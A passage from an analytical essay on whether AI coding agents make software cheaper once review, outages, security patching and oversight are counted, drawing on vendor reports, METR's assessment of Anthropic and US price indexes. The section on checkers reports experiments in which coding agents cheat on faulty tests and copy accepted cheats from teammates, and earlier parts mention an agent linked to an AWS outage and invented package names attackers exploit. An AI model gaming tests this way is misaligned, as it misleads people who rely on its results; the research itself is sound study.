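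Whether one extra percentage point in the failure rate matters depends on how much a failure costs. In the earlier example with Chen and Stratton's figures, agents saved about 2.2 hours per finished issue, worth $220 at $100 an hour. Suppose each issue needs one change. If a failure takes two people four hours to repair, it costs $800, so one more failure in every 100 changes adds only $8 per change. The extra failures cancel the saving only if the average failure costs more than $22,000, or about $7,300 if the rate rises by three points.

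AI-written code saves a small shop much more than failures cost it. A shop that sells $50,000 of goods a day loses at most $12,500 in a six-hour outage, and most failures are far less serious. For a bank or a large retailer, a single bad change can cost more than AI saves on thousands of good ones.

### What vendors found in 2026

Two large vendor reports from 2026 describe a much steeper decline than DORA does. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* uses two years of records from about 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. It compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use.

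| Measure | Change from low to high AI use |
|---|---|
| Monthly incidents | +57.9% |
| Bugs per developer | +54% |
| Bugs per pull request | +28.7% |
| Pull requests merged without any review | +31.3% |
| Deployments per week (a tenth of the data) | −11% |

These records of real work are better evidence than impressions, but Faros had no comparison group of teams whose AI use stayed the same. If a company grew, cut staff or began to record incidents more carefully during the two years, the method attributes the effects to AI. Chen and Stratton compared adopters with other firms and found no clear change in bug reports per developer. Their evidence on bugs is therefore stronger, though they have no data on outages.

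Faros also disagrees with DORA about who is at risk. DORA's main conclusion in 2025 was that AI makes strong teams better and struggling teams worse. Faros found the same decline in teams with strong engineering practices as in the others. Faros benefits if strong teams are worried too, because it sells software that tracks engineering work, and its recommendations include measuring incidents and setting up controls around AI agents.

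New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding report* (2026) surveyed 200 American technology managers who have a say in buying software. It found that 94% thought AI-written code was higher quality than human code when people reviewed it. Yet 78% reported more production incidents over the past 12 months, and 86% said senior staff were spending more time fixing code. About four in five had had at least one production problem with AI-written code in the previous six months. The most common were integration failures, compliance breaches, corrupted data and security holes, each affecting about three in ten companies. Some 62% said their teams often or always shipped AI-written code without checking it line by line.

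The survey can't show how large the increases were, since managers who saw one more incident gave the same answer as those who saw 50 more. New Relic also has a commercial interest in the findings. Its report calls the gap between review and production "the strategic opening for the observability category", meaning the monitoring tools it sells. The contrast between 94% and 78% is probably the most useful result, because managers had little reason to praise the code and also report trouble with it unless they had seen both.

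Figures like these also vary widely with the question asked. Dynatrace (2026), another monitoring company, cites a survey in which 43% of AI-written changes needed debugging in production. That is about ten times the change failure rate in DX's benchmark, so the respondents must have counted many minor repairs.

### Two disputed outages at Amazon

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week. The worst lasted six hours and kept customers from checking out, seeing prices or opening their accounts. More than 22,000 people reported problems to the tracking site Downdetector, according to Fortune (2026). Six hours is about 0.8% of a month, or roughly eight times the monthly downtime that a 99.9% uptime promise allows.

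The Financial Times reported that an internal Amazon document listed changes made with the help of generative AI as a factor in a series of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, and that someone removed the reference before the meeting about it. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, also reports CNBC's finding from internal documents that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, told staff that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established. He announced "controlled friction" for deployments to the most critical parts of the shop, meaning extra checks that deliberately slow changes.

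Amazon, however, says that the incidents were unrelated, that none involved AI-written code, and that only one involved an AI tool. In that case, it says, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had drawn from an out-of-date internal wiki. Amazon updated its internal guidance but denies that it introduced new approval rules for engineers who use AI.

Even if Amazon's account is complete, AI contributed to one outage without writing any of the faulty code. The tool made old, wrong information look current. Stricter review of AI-written code would not have caught that, but slower deployment to the checkout system might have limited the damage.

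In an earlier case, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had an outage in December 2025. Customers in one of its 39 regions lost access to Cost Explorer, which shows them what they are spending. The Financial Times blamed Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. Amazon answered that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", according to Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down*. TechEDT's *Amazon AI tool linked to reported 13-hour AWS outage* says the company also described safeguards it had put in place.

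The two explanations overlap. An agent can only damage what its permissions allow it to access. A person with the same overly broad permissions could have made the same mistake, but an agent takes many more actions in an hour. Companies that let agents act on running systems therefore have to spend more on deciding exactly what each agent may do.

Spotify more than doubled the number of code changes it merged each month and then reviewed its quality controls across the company, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). To handle the extra changes, it changed its testing, its monitoring and its capacity for rollbacks, which return a service to an earlier version. It also changed how it ranks competing workloads and automated more of its maintenance. A plan based on the price of code would miss the spending on all this work.

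### Why a prototype is not a service

Many of the most striking stories about cheap software involve programs with one or a few users. Such a program may do everything its author wants and still be far from ready for a hundred thousand customers.

Rare faults become common as use grows. A fault that occurs once in a million requests would appear about once in 27 years in a prototype that handles 100 requests a day, so the prototype's author would almost certainly never see it. It would appear ten times a day in a service that handles ten million. Heavy use also causes faults that don't occur at small scale, for example when two customers buy the last item at the same moment. Faulkner's replacement for Next.js had not yet run under heavy use when he announced it.

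A shop can't delete its data and start again the way a prototype's author can. Suppose it has 50 million old invoices and wants to store the tax on each one separately. A script that converts 1,000 a second needs almost 14 hours. Customers keep buying during that time, so the program has to work with both the old and the new layout, and the team needs a way to undo the changes if the script goes wrong halfway. An agent can write the script in minutes, but people need much longer to plan the switch, test it on a copy of the data and watch it run.

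The shop has other running costs that don't depend on who wrote its code. It needs backups, and somebody has to restore one from time to time to check that it works. Tax law may require the shop to keep invoices for years, while privacy law may require it to delete other customer data on request, and an auditor may ask for proof of both. Customers also need support. If 1% of 100,000 customers write in each month and each answer takes ten minutes, answering them takes about 167 hours a month, or roughly one full-time employee.

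The growing volume of cheap code also strains the systems that store and test it. Dynatrace cites a GitHub executive's figures of 1 billion commits in all of 2025 and about 275 million a week in 2026, a pace of about 14 billion a year. Anthropic merged around 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day by September. In Coelho's interview, Riggins says that Git, the standard program for recording code changes, could not keep up with that volume and disrupted Anthropic's continuous integration. The company replaced it with its own system, Scion, which cut processor and memory use 200-fold.

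Few companies will need to replace Git. The extra changes forced Anthropic to build new infrastructure, but it then did the same work with far fewer machines. Encore's *The State of AI-Native Software Delivery 2026* (2026), which draws on more than 25 studies, goes further and calls infrastructure the new bottleneck. However, Encore sells tools for managing infrastructure, and the evidence in the earlier sections points more strongly to review as the bottleneck.

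### How secure is AI-written code?

A vulnerability is a fault that an attacker can use, for example to read private data or take control of a server. Unlike an outage, it may cost nothing for years and then a great deal in a single attack.

Ordinary tests often miss vulnerabilities because the program still does what its users ask. Suppose the shop's invoice button opens a link that ends in the invoice number. The customer gets the right PDF, and every test passes. But if the program doesn't check who is asking, anyone can change the number in the link and download a stranger's invoice, including their name and address. If the request didn't include that check, an agent or a hurried developer may not think to add it.

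The most quoted measurement comes from Veracode, which sells security testing. It gave 80 programming tasks to more than 100 AI models, and 45% of the results contained a security weakness. *The maintenance bill nobody budgeted for* (confusedtechguy, 2026) reports that in Veracode's March 2026 update, AI-written code almost always ran correctly, but the share that was secure had stayed near 55% for two years. Veracode tested what models write when nobody asks for security or checks the result. The test has no score for people on the same tasks, so it can't show whether AI-written code is less secure than a typical developer's.

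According to Dubach, CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, found 2.74 times as many vulnerabilities in AI-written code as in human-written code. If CodeRabbit counted vulnerabilities per change, length could explain much of the difference, because AI-written changes tend to be longer. In Tran and colleagues' study, they were longer by a similar factor.

Academic evidence is thinner but points the same way. Bhati reports that the first release of Baumann and colleagues' records of real agent sessions showed more vulnerabilities in code written by agents than in code written by people. Bhati doesn't give the size of the difference, and developers may have given agents different work from what they did themselves. Liu and colleagues' large count found roughly one security problem for every 13 commits signed by an AI tool, but it has no human comparison. Many of these problems are probably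 warnings about risky habits that no attacker could exploit.

AI tools may also recommend software components that don't exist, a mistake that people seldom make. Most programs rely on components that strangers have written and published. Confusedtechguy describes a study by Spracklen and colleagues (2025), who collected 2.23 million code samples from 16 models. Nearly one in five samples named an invented component, and 58% of the invented names came up again when the researchers repeated their requests. An attacker can therefore find out which names a model tends to invent, publish malicious software under one of them and wait for developers or their agents to install it. The models in that study are now old and current ones may make the mistake less often, but a company still has to check each new component.

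AI-written code is probably somewhat less secure than human code when nobody checks it, but no study yet reliably measures the difference for the tools of late 2026. Checking is fairly cheap, though. According to Bhati, GitHub scans changes by coding agents for vulnerabilities, components with known flaws and accidentally included passwords before the pull request is final. GitHub says the same checks on its own agent have stopped hundreds of potential leaks and vulnerabilities since 2025.

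### The cost of patching

Companies that write no code with AI also have security costs, because their programs contain other people's components. When someone finds a flaw in a component, every company that uses it has to install a corrected version, or patch, and test that nothing else breaks.

Finding a flaw in widely used software can cost far less than patching it. Suppose an AI tool finds one for $1,000 of tokens. If 10,000 companies use the affected component and each spends an hour on the patch at $100, the patching costs $1 million in total. Cheaper discovery doesn't make each patch cheaper, and it can lead to many more patches.

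Researchers and companies reported more than 46,000 software flaws in 2025, a record and about 127 a day, according to confusedtechguy. Dubach reports that the average program audited by Black Duck, which sells tools for checking components, contained 581 known vulnerabilities in 2026, up from 280 a year earlier. The code may not have got worse, since people may have found more of the flaws that were already there, but the company has the same work to do either way. If each flaw took an hour to fix at $100 an hour, clearing 581 instead of 280 would cost $30,100 more, though one update often removes several at once.

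Companies could save money by patching only the flaws that attackers use. Attackers used 883 flaws in 2025, fewer than 2% of the number reported that year. But it is hard to know which ones to patch in time. Among flaws that attackers do use, the median time between publication and the first attack fell from 771 days in 2018 to about four hours in 2024, and by 2025 attackers were using most of them before publication. A company that patches once a month is therefore exposed for weeks. One that responds within hours needs staff on call for security as well as for outages, and will still be too late for some attacks.

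Installing every update immediately is also risky. In September 2025 a self-spreading program called Shai-Hulud stole the passwords of people who maintain popular components and published infected versions of more than 500 components. Investigators think its makers wrote parts of it with AI. An infected update may be online for only a few hours, so a company that waits a day would often avoid it, but waiting also leaves known flaws unfixed. Somebody has to weigh the two risks for each update or pay for a service that does.

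The volunteers who maintain the components also lose time to false reports. The project behind curl, a small program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, used to pay rewards for reports of security flaws. By mid-2025 only about 5% of the reports were genuine, and about 20% appeared to come from AI. At an hour per report, that is 20 hours of work for each real flaw. The project ended the rewards in January 2026.

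Attackers also use agents directly. *AI risk and resilience* (2026), from Google's security business Mandiant, describes a shift this year from attackers asking a chatbot for help to using AI agents that run several stages of an attack and decide what to do next. Mandiant, which sells services to help defenders respond faster, concludes that they have to do so.

The same tools also make defence cheaper. If the maker of the component in the example runs the $1,000 search before releasing it, one developer fixes the flaw once, and 10,000 companies never need the patch. Sumner's team put the translated version of Bun through 11 rounds of security review after the merge, when few projects of its size could have afforded that many by hand. Confusedtechguy's argument that attacks have become much cheaper while defence has not is more convincing for old software, whose makers may have moved on and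 whose users still have to install every patch. It seems too strong for new software, because the makers can search it before release.

Old code also contains a limited number of flaws. AI tools may therefore cause a costly wave of patches that subsides as the worst flaws disappear, as long as people don't add new flaws faster than they remove old ones.

### Incidents per change

A team that makes twice as many changes will probably have more incidents even if AI-written code is as reliable as human code. To find out whether AI-written code is less reliable, researchers have to measure incidents relative to the amount of work done.

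Faros reports that incidents per merged pull request rose by 242.7%, and concludes that the probability of an incident for each pull request more than tripled. Ardan Labs' *AI-Generated Code Quality* (2026) argues that the ratio can't show this, because Faros did not trace incidents to the changes that caused them.

The ratio is also hard to reconcile with Faros' other figures. Monthly incidents rose by 57.9%, so incidents per pull request could have risen by 242.7% only if the number of pull requests had fallen by more than half. Yet Faros reports that each developer merged 16.2% more pull requests. The measures may use data from different companies. Averages of percentage changes can also mislead, since a team that goes from one incident to five counts as a 400% increase.

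Dividing the rise in monthly incidents by Faros' measures of output gives much smaller changes. The table assumes team sizes stayed the same.

| Measure of output | Change in output | Change in incidents per unit of output |
|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests | +16.2% | +36% |
| Completed tasks | +33.7% | +18% |
| Completed epics (large features) | +66.2% | −5% |
| Lines changed in pull requests | about +76% | −10% |

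The last row combines the 16.2% with a 51.3% rise in the average size of a pull request. AI tends to write longer code than people, so counting lines overstates the work done, while counting pull requests understates it because each now contains more. Completed tasks are perhaps the fairest of the four measures, but they include work other than code. Incidents per unit of useful work probably rose little or not at all in these teams. Faros wants to examine in a later edition whether the increase remains after adjusting for size.

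The studies by Tran and by He, which followed individual code changes, also found no sign that AI led companies to reverse a larger share of them. But reversing a change is only one way to repair a failure. The investor Tunguz reports that Replit, which makes an AI coding tool, doubled its team and tripled each engineer's output while incidents stayed flat. If the total number of incidents stayed flat, incidents per unit of output fell by about five-sixths, but if the rate per unit of output stayed flat, there were six times as many incidents.

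Either ratio is useful for judging the code, but the people on call have to deal with the total number of failures. Suppose a team used to make 100 changes a month, 5% of which failed, and now makes 200 with the same failure rate. At $800 per failure, the repair cost per change is still $40, but the monthly repair cost rises from $4,000 to $8,000 and the same six people get twice as many calls. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* describes studies in which developers release more software but also work longer hours and fix more problems after release. Unless the company hires more people to share the calls, its developers do some of the extra repair work in their evenings, and that time doesn't appear in any budget.

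## Can AI make checking and operating software cheap too?

Reviewing, repairing and running software are still expensive because people do most of the work. Developers such as Laurie Voss expect AI to take over these stages next, but the evidence that it can is much stronger for some stages than others.

### AI code review

An AI reviewer reads a proposed change and the code around it, then comments on possible faults. If a review takes as many steps as the 50-step coding job described earlier, its tokens cost about $1.76 at Opus 5.5 prices, while 15 minutes of a colleague's time costs $25.

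Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the best figure on what such reviews catch. Claude now reviews every change proposed to Anthropic's code. Anthropic looked back at earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chat service, and found that these reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them. Its engineers had missed all of the bugs, so the reviews would have added to what people catch, but the other two-thirds would still have reached users. Anthropic sells Claude, so it has an interest in the result.

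In the earlier example, repairing failures costs a team an average of $40 per change. Catching a third of the failures saves about $13 per change, or $11.60 after paying for the tokens. But false alarms take time to dismiss. If each one takes a developer five minutes, the saving disappears once the tool raises more than about 1.4 false alarms per change.

An AI reviewer did much better on a narrower job. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), it checked solutions from teams of coding agents and approved only 1 of the 172 that cheated on a test. All the cheats exploited the same kind of faulty test, which makes them easier to find than an unknown fault in a large program.

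In the Harvard study, 79% of firms had an AI review tool but people still did most of the reviewing, so buying one has clearly not removed the review queue. The 79% figure is weaker evidence of how good the tools are, because it counts firms and not reviews, and a firm may use its tool on only some changes or forbid it to approve any. The company that set out to double its merged pull requests relied on automated review far more and merged many changes that no person had read. How far AI replaces human reviewers therefore depends partly on how much risk managers accept.

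### Code that nobody reads

Honeycomb, which sells monitoring tools, lets an AI agent write some of its code changes unsupervised. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* explains that an engineer starts the agent from a task description or a comment. The agent's share of merged changes rose from 0.3% in April 2026 to 8.4% in June. The changes are small, at roughly 60 lines each, and people still review them, so Honeycomb has removed the work of supervising the agent but not of reading its code.

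Sumner merged the Bun rewrite after 11 days. At 500 lines an hour, one person would have needed more than 1,000 hours to read even the original program. Sumner relied instead on the old test suite, Rust's compiler and other agents to check the new code, but they missed 19 faults.

A company that has no finished program to compare new code with can rely on users to find faults after release, as the makers of the game Spawn do. That may be acceptable in a game, but a bank can't let its customers find the errors in their balances. This approach isn't always cheap either, as Spawn's token bill shows.

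Companies can also limit the damage done by a code change that nobody has read. Honeycomb separates the parts of its system so that a fault in one does not spread, gives programs only the access they need, and puts new features behind switches that can turn them off. It credits this design for the fact that AI has not caused it any spectacular failures. But someone has to build and maintain these protections before a company starts using AI agents.

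### Machine-checked proofs

A machine-checked proof shows that a program gives the right answer for every case a specification covers, while a test shows this only for the cases somebody tried.

For the online shop's invoices, a developer could write a specification in a formal language stating that, for any list of prices, the tax equals 20% of the total, rounded to the nearest cent. A tool turns the program and the specification into logical statements, and a person, an automatic prover or an AI model looks for a step-by-step proof that the program always meets the specification. A separate program then checks every step. SPARK, a version of the programming language Ada, works roughly this way, with the specification written as annotations in the code.

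AI is well suited to writing proofs that code meets its specification, because a proof checker rejects a wrong proof no matter who wrote it. A hundred failed attempts use up some tokens, but nobody has to read them. Writing proofs by hand took so much expert time that companies reserved them mainly for critical software, such as aircraft controls. If AI makes proofs cheap, this kind of checking could become nearly free as well.

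Someone still has to get the specification right. If it requires rounding the tax on each item, the checker will accept the wrong invoices from the earlier example. A proof about the tax doesn't show whether a stranger can download the invoice unless the specification also covers access. The proof also relies on everything outside the program, such as the database, behaving as described.

Proofs therefore save the most when the specification is much shorter than the program. A sorting program may run to hundreds of lines, but its specification needs only two conditions: the output contains the same items as the input, and they are in order. Nobody can write a comparable specification for an invoice page that customers find easy to use. *Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) reviews 23 studies and finds the best support for combining AI with established methods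 such as static analysis, testing and proofs, while people remain responsible for specifying what the software should do.

### Finding the cause of an incident

Anthropic reports that a routine upgrade once began crashing tens of thousands of AI training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the affected machines and a little written context. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to a single debugging option and confirmed a fix in about two hours. This work would normally take two to three days. In April 2026, Claude also made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer who oversaw the work thought a person would have needed four years.

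These are successes that Anthropic chose to describe, so they can't show how often an agent finds the right cause. At Honeycomb, AI sometimes helped engineers find the cause quickly and sometimes sent them after "a confident, wrong answer". The company thinks it is too early to say whether AI makes incidents less severe.

Honeycomb reported an average of about 18.5 incidents a quarter in 2024, then 32 in the first quarter of 2026 and 53 in the second, while it merged about 2.5 times as many changes as before. To keep total repair time at the 2024 level, the company would have had to resolve each second-quarter incident in about 35% of the time it used to take. Honeycomb says the extra incidents strained the teams that handled them.

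Diagnosis is also only part of the response, so an agent that finds causes ten times as fast does not cut the total cost to a tenth.

### Eight times as much code at Anthropic

The strongest evidence that AI can speed up more than writing code comes from the companies that build it. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per person per day as in 2024, and by May Claude was writing more than 80% of the code they merged. Anthropic says the gain in productivity was almost certainly smaller than eightfold, because the figure measures quantity rather than quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI had quadrupled their output, which Anthropic also thinks is somewhat too high.

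In his note, which gives his own opinion and not METR's, Kwa uses the eightfold figure to estimate the change in a researcher's total output. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI speeds up nothing else. In the simplest model, output is the square root of code multiplied by the square root of other work. Eight times the code with the same amount of other work gives √8, or about 2.83, times the output.

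That model sets the elasticity of substitution between code and other work at 1. Kwa then lets it vary, much as Demirer and colleagues did for the stages of software production, except that his researchers can move the hours they save on coding to other work. With half the time originally spent on coding, his equations are

*U* = [0.5 × *g*^(*σ* − 1) + 0.5]^(1/(*σ* − 1)) and *M* = *g*^*σ* × *U*^(1 − *σ*)

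*U* is the growth in total output, *g* the growth in code per hour of coding, *σ* the elasticity and *M* the growth in total code, which is 8. The table shows what has to be true for each elasticity. The first row applies the equations to Demirer and colleagues' estimate of 0.25, and the other rows are Kwa's results.

| Elasticity | Code per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Total output |
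|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | about 270 times | 1.5% | 2.5 times |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

The last column hardly changes with the elasticity. With a low elasticity, researchers would write eight times as much code only if coding had become extremely fast, which would free a lot of time for other work. With a high elasticity, they would spend nearly all their time coding, and coding would have sped up less.

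Kwa uses the middle columns to argue that the elasticity is at least 0.5. This follows if coding has become less than 23 times as fast per hour and Anthropic's staff still spend more than 17% of their time on it, both of which he finds reasonable to believe. If the elasticity were zero, code and other work would be needed in fixed proportions, and the amount of code could at most double because other work would limit it.

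The 0.25 comes from developers on GitHub who used autocomplete, and from a model in which people could not shift their effort to later stages. Kwa's 0.5 is for researchers at one AI company who direct agents and can shift their time. Both estimates could be right, and the higher one may be a better guide to what agents can do when a company reorganises its work around them. But the higher estimate depends on eight times as much code being worth eight times as much.

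### Wordy code and barely useful code

Kwa says the true gain could be smaller, partly because AI may make code wordier. Ten developers in METR's first trial completed tasks both with and without AI, and they added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines with it. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy as before, which is Kwa's central estimate, the eightfold increase shrinks to about 4.4-fold. Under the same assumptions about time and speed, the lower limit on the elasticity falls from 0.5 to about 0.38.

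For total output, he uses a version of the model in which AI speeds up unimportant code much more than important code. Researchers' output then rises by a factor of 1.8 to 2.1, compared with 2.3 to 2.7 without the correction for wordiness. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the increase. Anthropic's code per person was 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of it, and within two quarters it rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times the old level.

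Researchers may also produce barely useful code that they would never have written by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws all the dependencies between a project's tasks. If half of Anthropic's code is of this kind and worth a tenth as much as ordinary code, eight times the code is worth 4.4 times as much as before, and the simplest model gives 2.1 times the output. If the code is also 1.83 times as wordy, output is only about 1.5 times what it was.

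Kwa adds that researchers may spend more time on code simply because writing it with AI is fun. But AI probably helps with other work too. If it makes that work 1.3 times as productive, the simplest model gives 3.2 times the output instead of 2.8. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5 times, which at the same pay would cut the labour cost of a unit of research by 60%, before the cost of tokens.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

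METR examined Anthropic more closely in the autumn. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on models, staffing and computing power. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

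Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate uses an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025 the index has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4.

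METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration and is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain it. By that guess, AI alone made progress roughly 1.7 times as fast, compared with 1.9 times for all causes together.

Estimating how much more productive researchers must be to double the pace of progress takes further assumptions. Kwa cites a formula by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that implies a factor of about 3.5. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, puts it at about 10. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Better methods are only one source of progress, alongside the computing power used for training, so she estimates that methods must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods also takes computing power for experiments. In her model, she accounts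 for this by squaring the figure, which gives a labour speedup of four to nine times. She raises it to 10 because each improvement is harder to find than the last.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times, which fits Cotra's figure. But developers have both overestimated and underestimated their speedups. In May, METR (2026) gave little weight to an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

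Outsiders can't check the central conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, told a British parliamentary committee on 4 December that the company broadly agrees with METR but will not release the omitted material, and accepted that this makes the work hard to verify. In August Anthropic had reported publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of that report gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup and described a higher figure as plausible.

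The assessment is good evidence that people's time for checking does not limit every company to the small gains found on GitHub. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But the assessment covers benchmark scores on tasks with clear answers, which a machine can check. An ordinary software company has to satisfy customers whose wishes are less clear, and it doesn't have Anthropic's unreleased models or researchers.

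### Checkers that share the author's mistakes

An AI review can rest on the same misunderstanding as the code, just as an agent's own tests can. If the request for the invoice feature does not specify how to round the tax, a reviewer built on the same model may well make the same wrong assumption, and ten such reviewers would be little better than one. A reviewer given the tax rules or an old invoice could find the mistake, but someone has to supply that information.

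Agents can also learn bad habits from each other. Vaid, at Harvard Business School, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem that came with a faulty test. It could submit correct code that failed the test, report the fault, or break its instructions and cheat by writing code that passed the test. In some experiments, agents could see what their teammates had submitted and whether it had been accepted.

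| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, rejected by an AI reviewer in nearly every case | 34% |

The last row comes from the experiment in which the reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat went on to cheat. A company would therefore pay for many more rejected attempts, and a less reliable reviewer would let more cheats through.

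The effect depends heavily on the model. Most of these results come from GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, Mawer (2026) planted an approved cheat in a project and ran Claude Code on it 200 times. No run copied the cheat, but none removed it. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of his experiments, so they don't measure how often one would appear at a real company.

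Some precautions are cheap. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody warned them, compared with 12 after one warning from an honest agent and 2 after two. Warnings worked much less well once the system had accepted a cheat, with 82% of agents still cheating after one warning. Starting a new agent with only written notes from the previous one removed most of the tendency to cheat again on the next problem. Companies can also hide rejected work from other agents, though those agents then can't learn from honest failures.

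### Who answers for a failure

Even a very good AI reviewer can't take responsibility for a customer's loss. Alenezi finds that the literature treats accountability as work people must keep, including responsibility for any risk that remains after the checks. Companies are already adding rules to keep people accountable. Woodruff reports that, according to one engineer interviewed for the Harvard study, the company began requiring a senior colleague to approve all AI-generated code after AI-written changes caused outages.

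This kind of approval is worth little if the person signing doesn't understand the change. At the 15 minutes and $100 an hour used earlier, having a named person understand every change costs $25 per change, even if the tokens are free. AI can reduce that cost by making changes smaller or explaining them better, but a company can eliminate it only by deciding that some changes don't need anyone to understand them.

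## Has software become cheaper for those who buy it?

If AI had made software nearly free to produce, competing sellers would have had to cut prices. Official US figures up to 2026 show that software prices fell by a few percent at most for businesses and rose sharply for households. Prices are an imperfect test, though, because they cover much more than production and because statisticians find software hard to measure.

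### What a price pays for

Suppose a business program costs $100 per user per month and its maker spends $25 of that on development. If writing code accounts for 30% of that spending, free code saves $7.50. Even if competition forces the maker to pass on the whole saving, the price falls only to $92.50. That price still covers sales, support, servers and profit.

A software maker may not have to pass on its savings from cheaper code, because a customer with ten years of records in one system will hesitate to move them to a rival that charges less.

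Buyers also pay for trust. Siew (2026), in *Software is dead. Long live software*, an essay on the site of the investment firm Pebblebed, observes that people readily release AI-written note-takers and diet apps but seldom copies of the payment company Stripe. A shop loses its margin of perhaps 1–3% if a payment service blocks a genuine purchase, but the whole amount is lost if the service lets a fraud through. Managers also like to have a supplier to blame.

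Buyers spend much of their money on work outside the software itself. Siew puts the revenue of Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer records, at about $41.5 billion a year. Other companies earn about $24 billion fitting that software to customers' needs, or 58 cents for every dollar Salesforce earns. Much of that work is getting departments to agree on how they operate, which cheaper code does little to speed up.

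### Official prices for business software

A price index tracks the price of a product over time, with the price in a chosen year set to 100. Two US agencies publish indexes for software. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) collects the prices that sellers charge and households pay. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the national accounts, estimates the price of the software that companies and governments invest in.

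The business software figures below come from BEA's *Gross Private Domestic Investment* and *Government Gross Investment*, and from BLS's *Producer Price Index by Industry* and *Producer Price Index by Commodity*. They cover different periods, and the BLS figures are not seasonally adjusted.

| What the index covers | Period | Change in price |
|---|---|---|
| All software that companies invest in (BEA) | year to first quarter of 2026 | −3.6% |
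| Software for national defence (BEA) | year to second quarter of 2026 | −0.9% |
| All software publishers (BLS) | January to May 2026 | +1.7% |
| Application software (BLS) | December 2025 to April 2026 | +7.8% |
| System and application software, without maintenance, support and games (BLS) | November 2025 to March 2026 | −2.2% |
| IT support and consulting (BLS) | June to October 2026 | +4.5% |

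The broadest of these measures fell 3.6%, faster than the average decline of about 1.6% a year between 2017 and the third quarter of 2025, calculated from BEA's *Private fixed investment, chained price index*. But the index varies too much from quarter to quarter for one year to prove that the decline has sped up. It fell at an annual rate of 12.0% in the second quarter of 2025, rose at 7.1% in the third, and fell at 11.7% in the first quarter of 2026.

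Producer prices overall rose 6.5% in the year to October 2026, according to BLS's *Producer Price Index up 6.5 percent for the year ended October 2026*. Software whose price stayed level therefore became cheaper relative to other things, but this was also happening long before AI. The index for all software publishers has risen only about 5% since December 2003.

### Software that nobody sells

The price indexes are least reliable for software that a company writes for itself, which economists call own-account software. Nobody sells it, so there is no price to collect. BEA has to estimate one, largely from the prices of packaged software and programmers' wages.

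BEA's *Price Index for Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products* put packaged software at 756 in 1985, and BEA put it at 91 in 2024, a fall of 88%. Over almost the same period, the index for own-account software fell only about 18%, from 109.5 in BEA's series to 89.8 in 2023. Programmers of both kinds of software gained better languages, tools and computers, so much of the gap probably comes from how the indexes are calculated.

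If an in-house tool used to take ten days of a programmer's time at $800 a day and takes five with AI, its cost has halved from $8,000 to $4,000. An index based only on wages would show no change, because the daily wage is the same. BEA adjusts its index for productivity, but the index can fall only as far as that adjustment allows. If AI has made internal tools far cheaper, as Alderson argues, the official figures for in-house software would be the most likely to miss it.

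Custom software, which a company orders from an outside developer, has a similar problem because BEA estimates its price in much the same way. The estimated price fell 4.8% between 2020 and 2024, with no sudden drop after AI assistants appeared. The series ends before agents became common.

### Why consumers paid more

For 25 years the official price of consumer software fell by an average of 5.3% a year, but between November 2025 and March 2026 it rose by about 20%, an annual rate of 73%. In the Federal Reserve note *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation*, Barbarino, Diercks and Miran (2026) investigated how much of this increase was real.

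Part of the increase came from storage media. The BLS category includes flash drives and blank discs as well as software, and demand from AI data centres had pushed up the price of memory chips. The 20 best-selling flash drives cost about 70% more than in November. Barbarino and colleagues estimate that storage accounted for between a tenth and a quarter of the rise, depending on its weight in the index.

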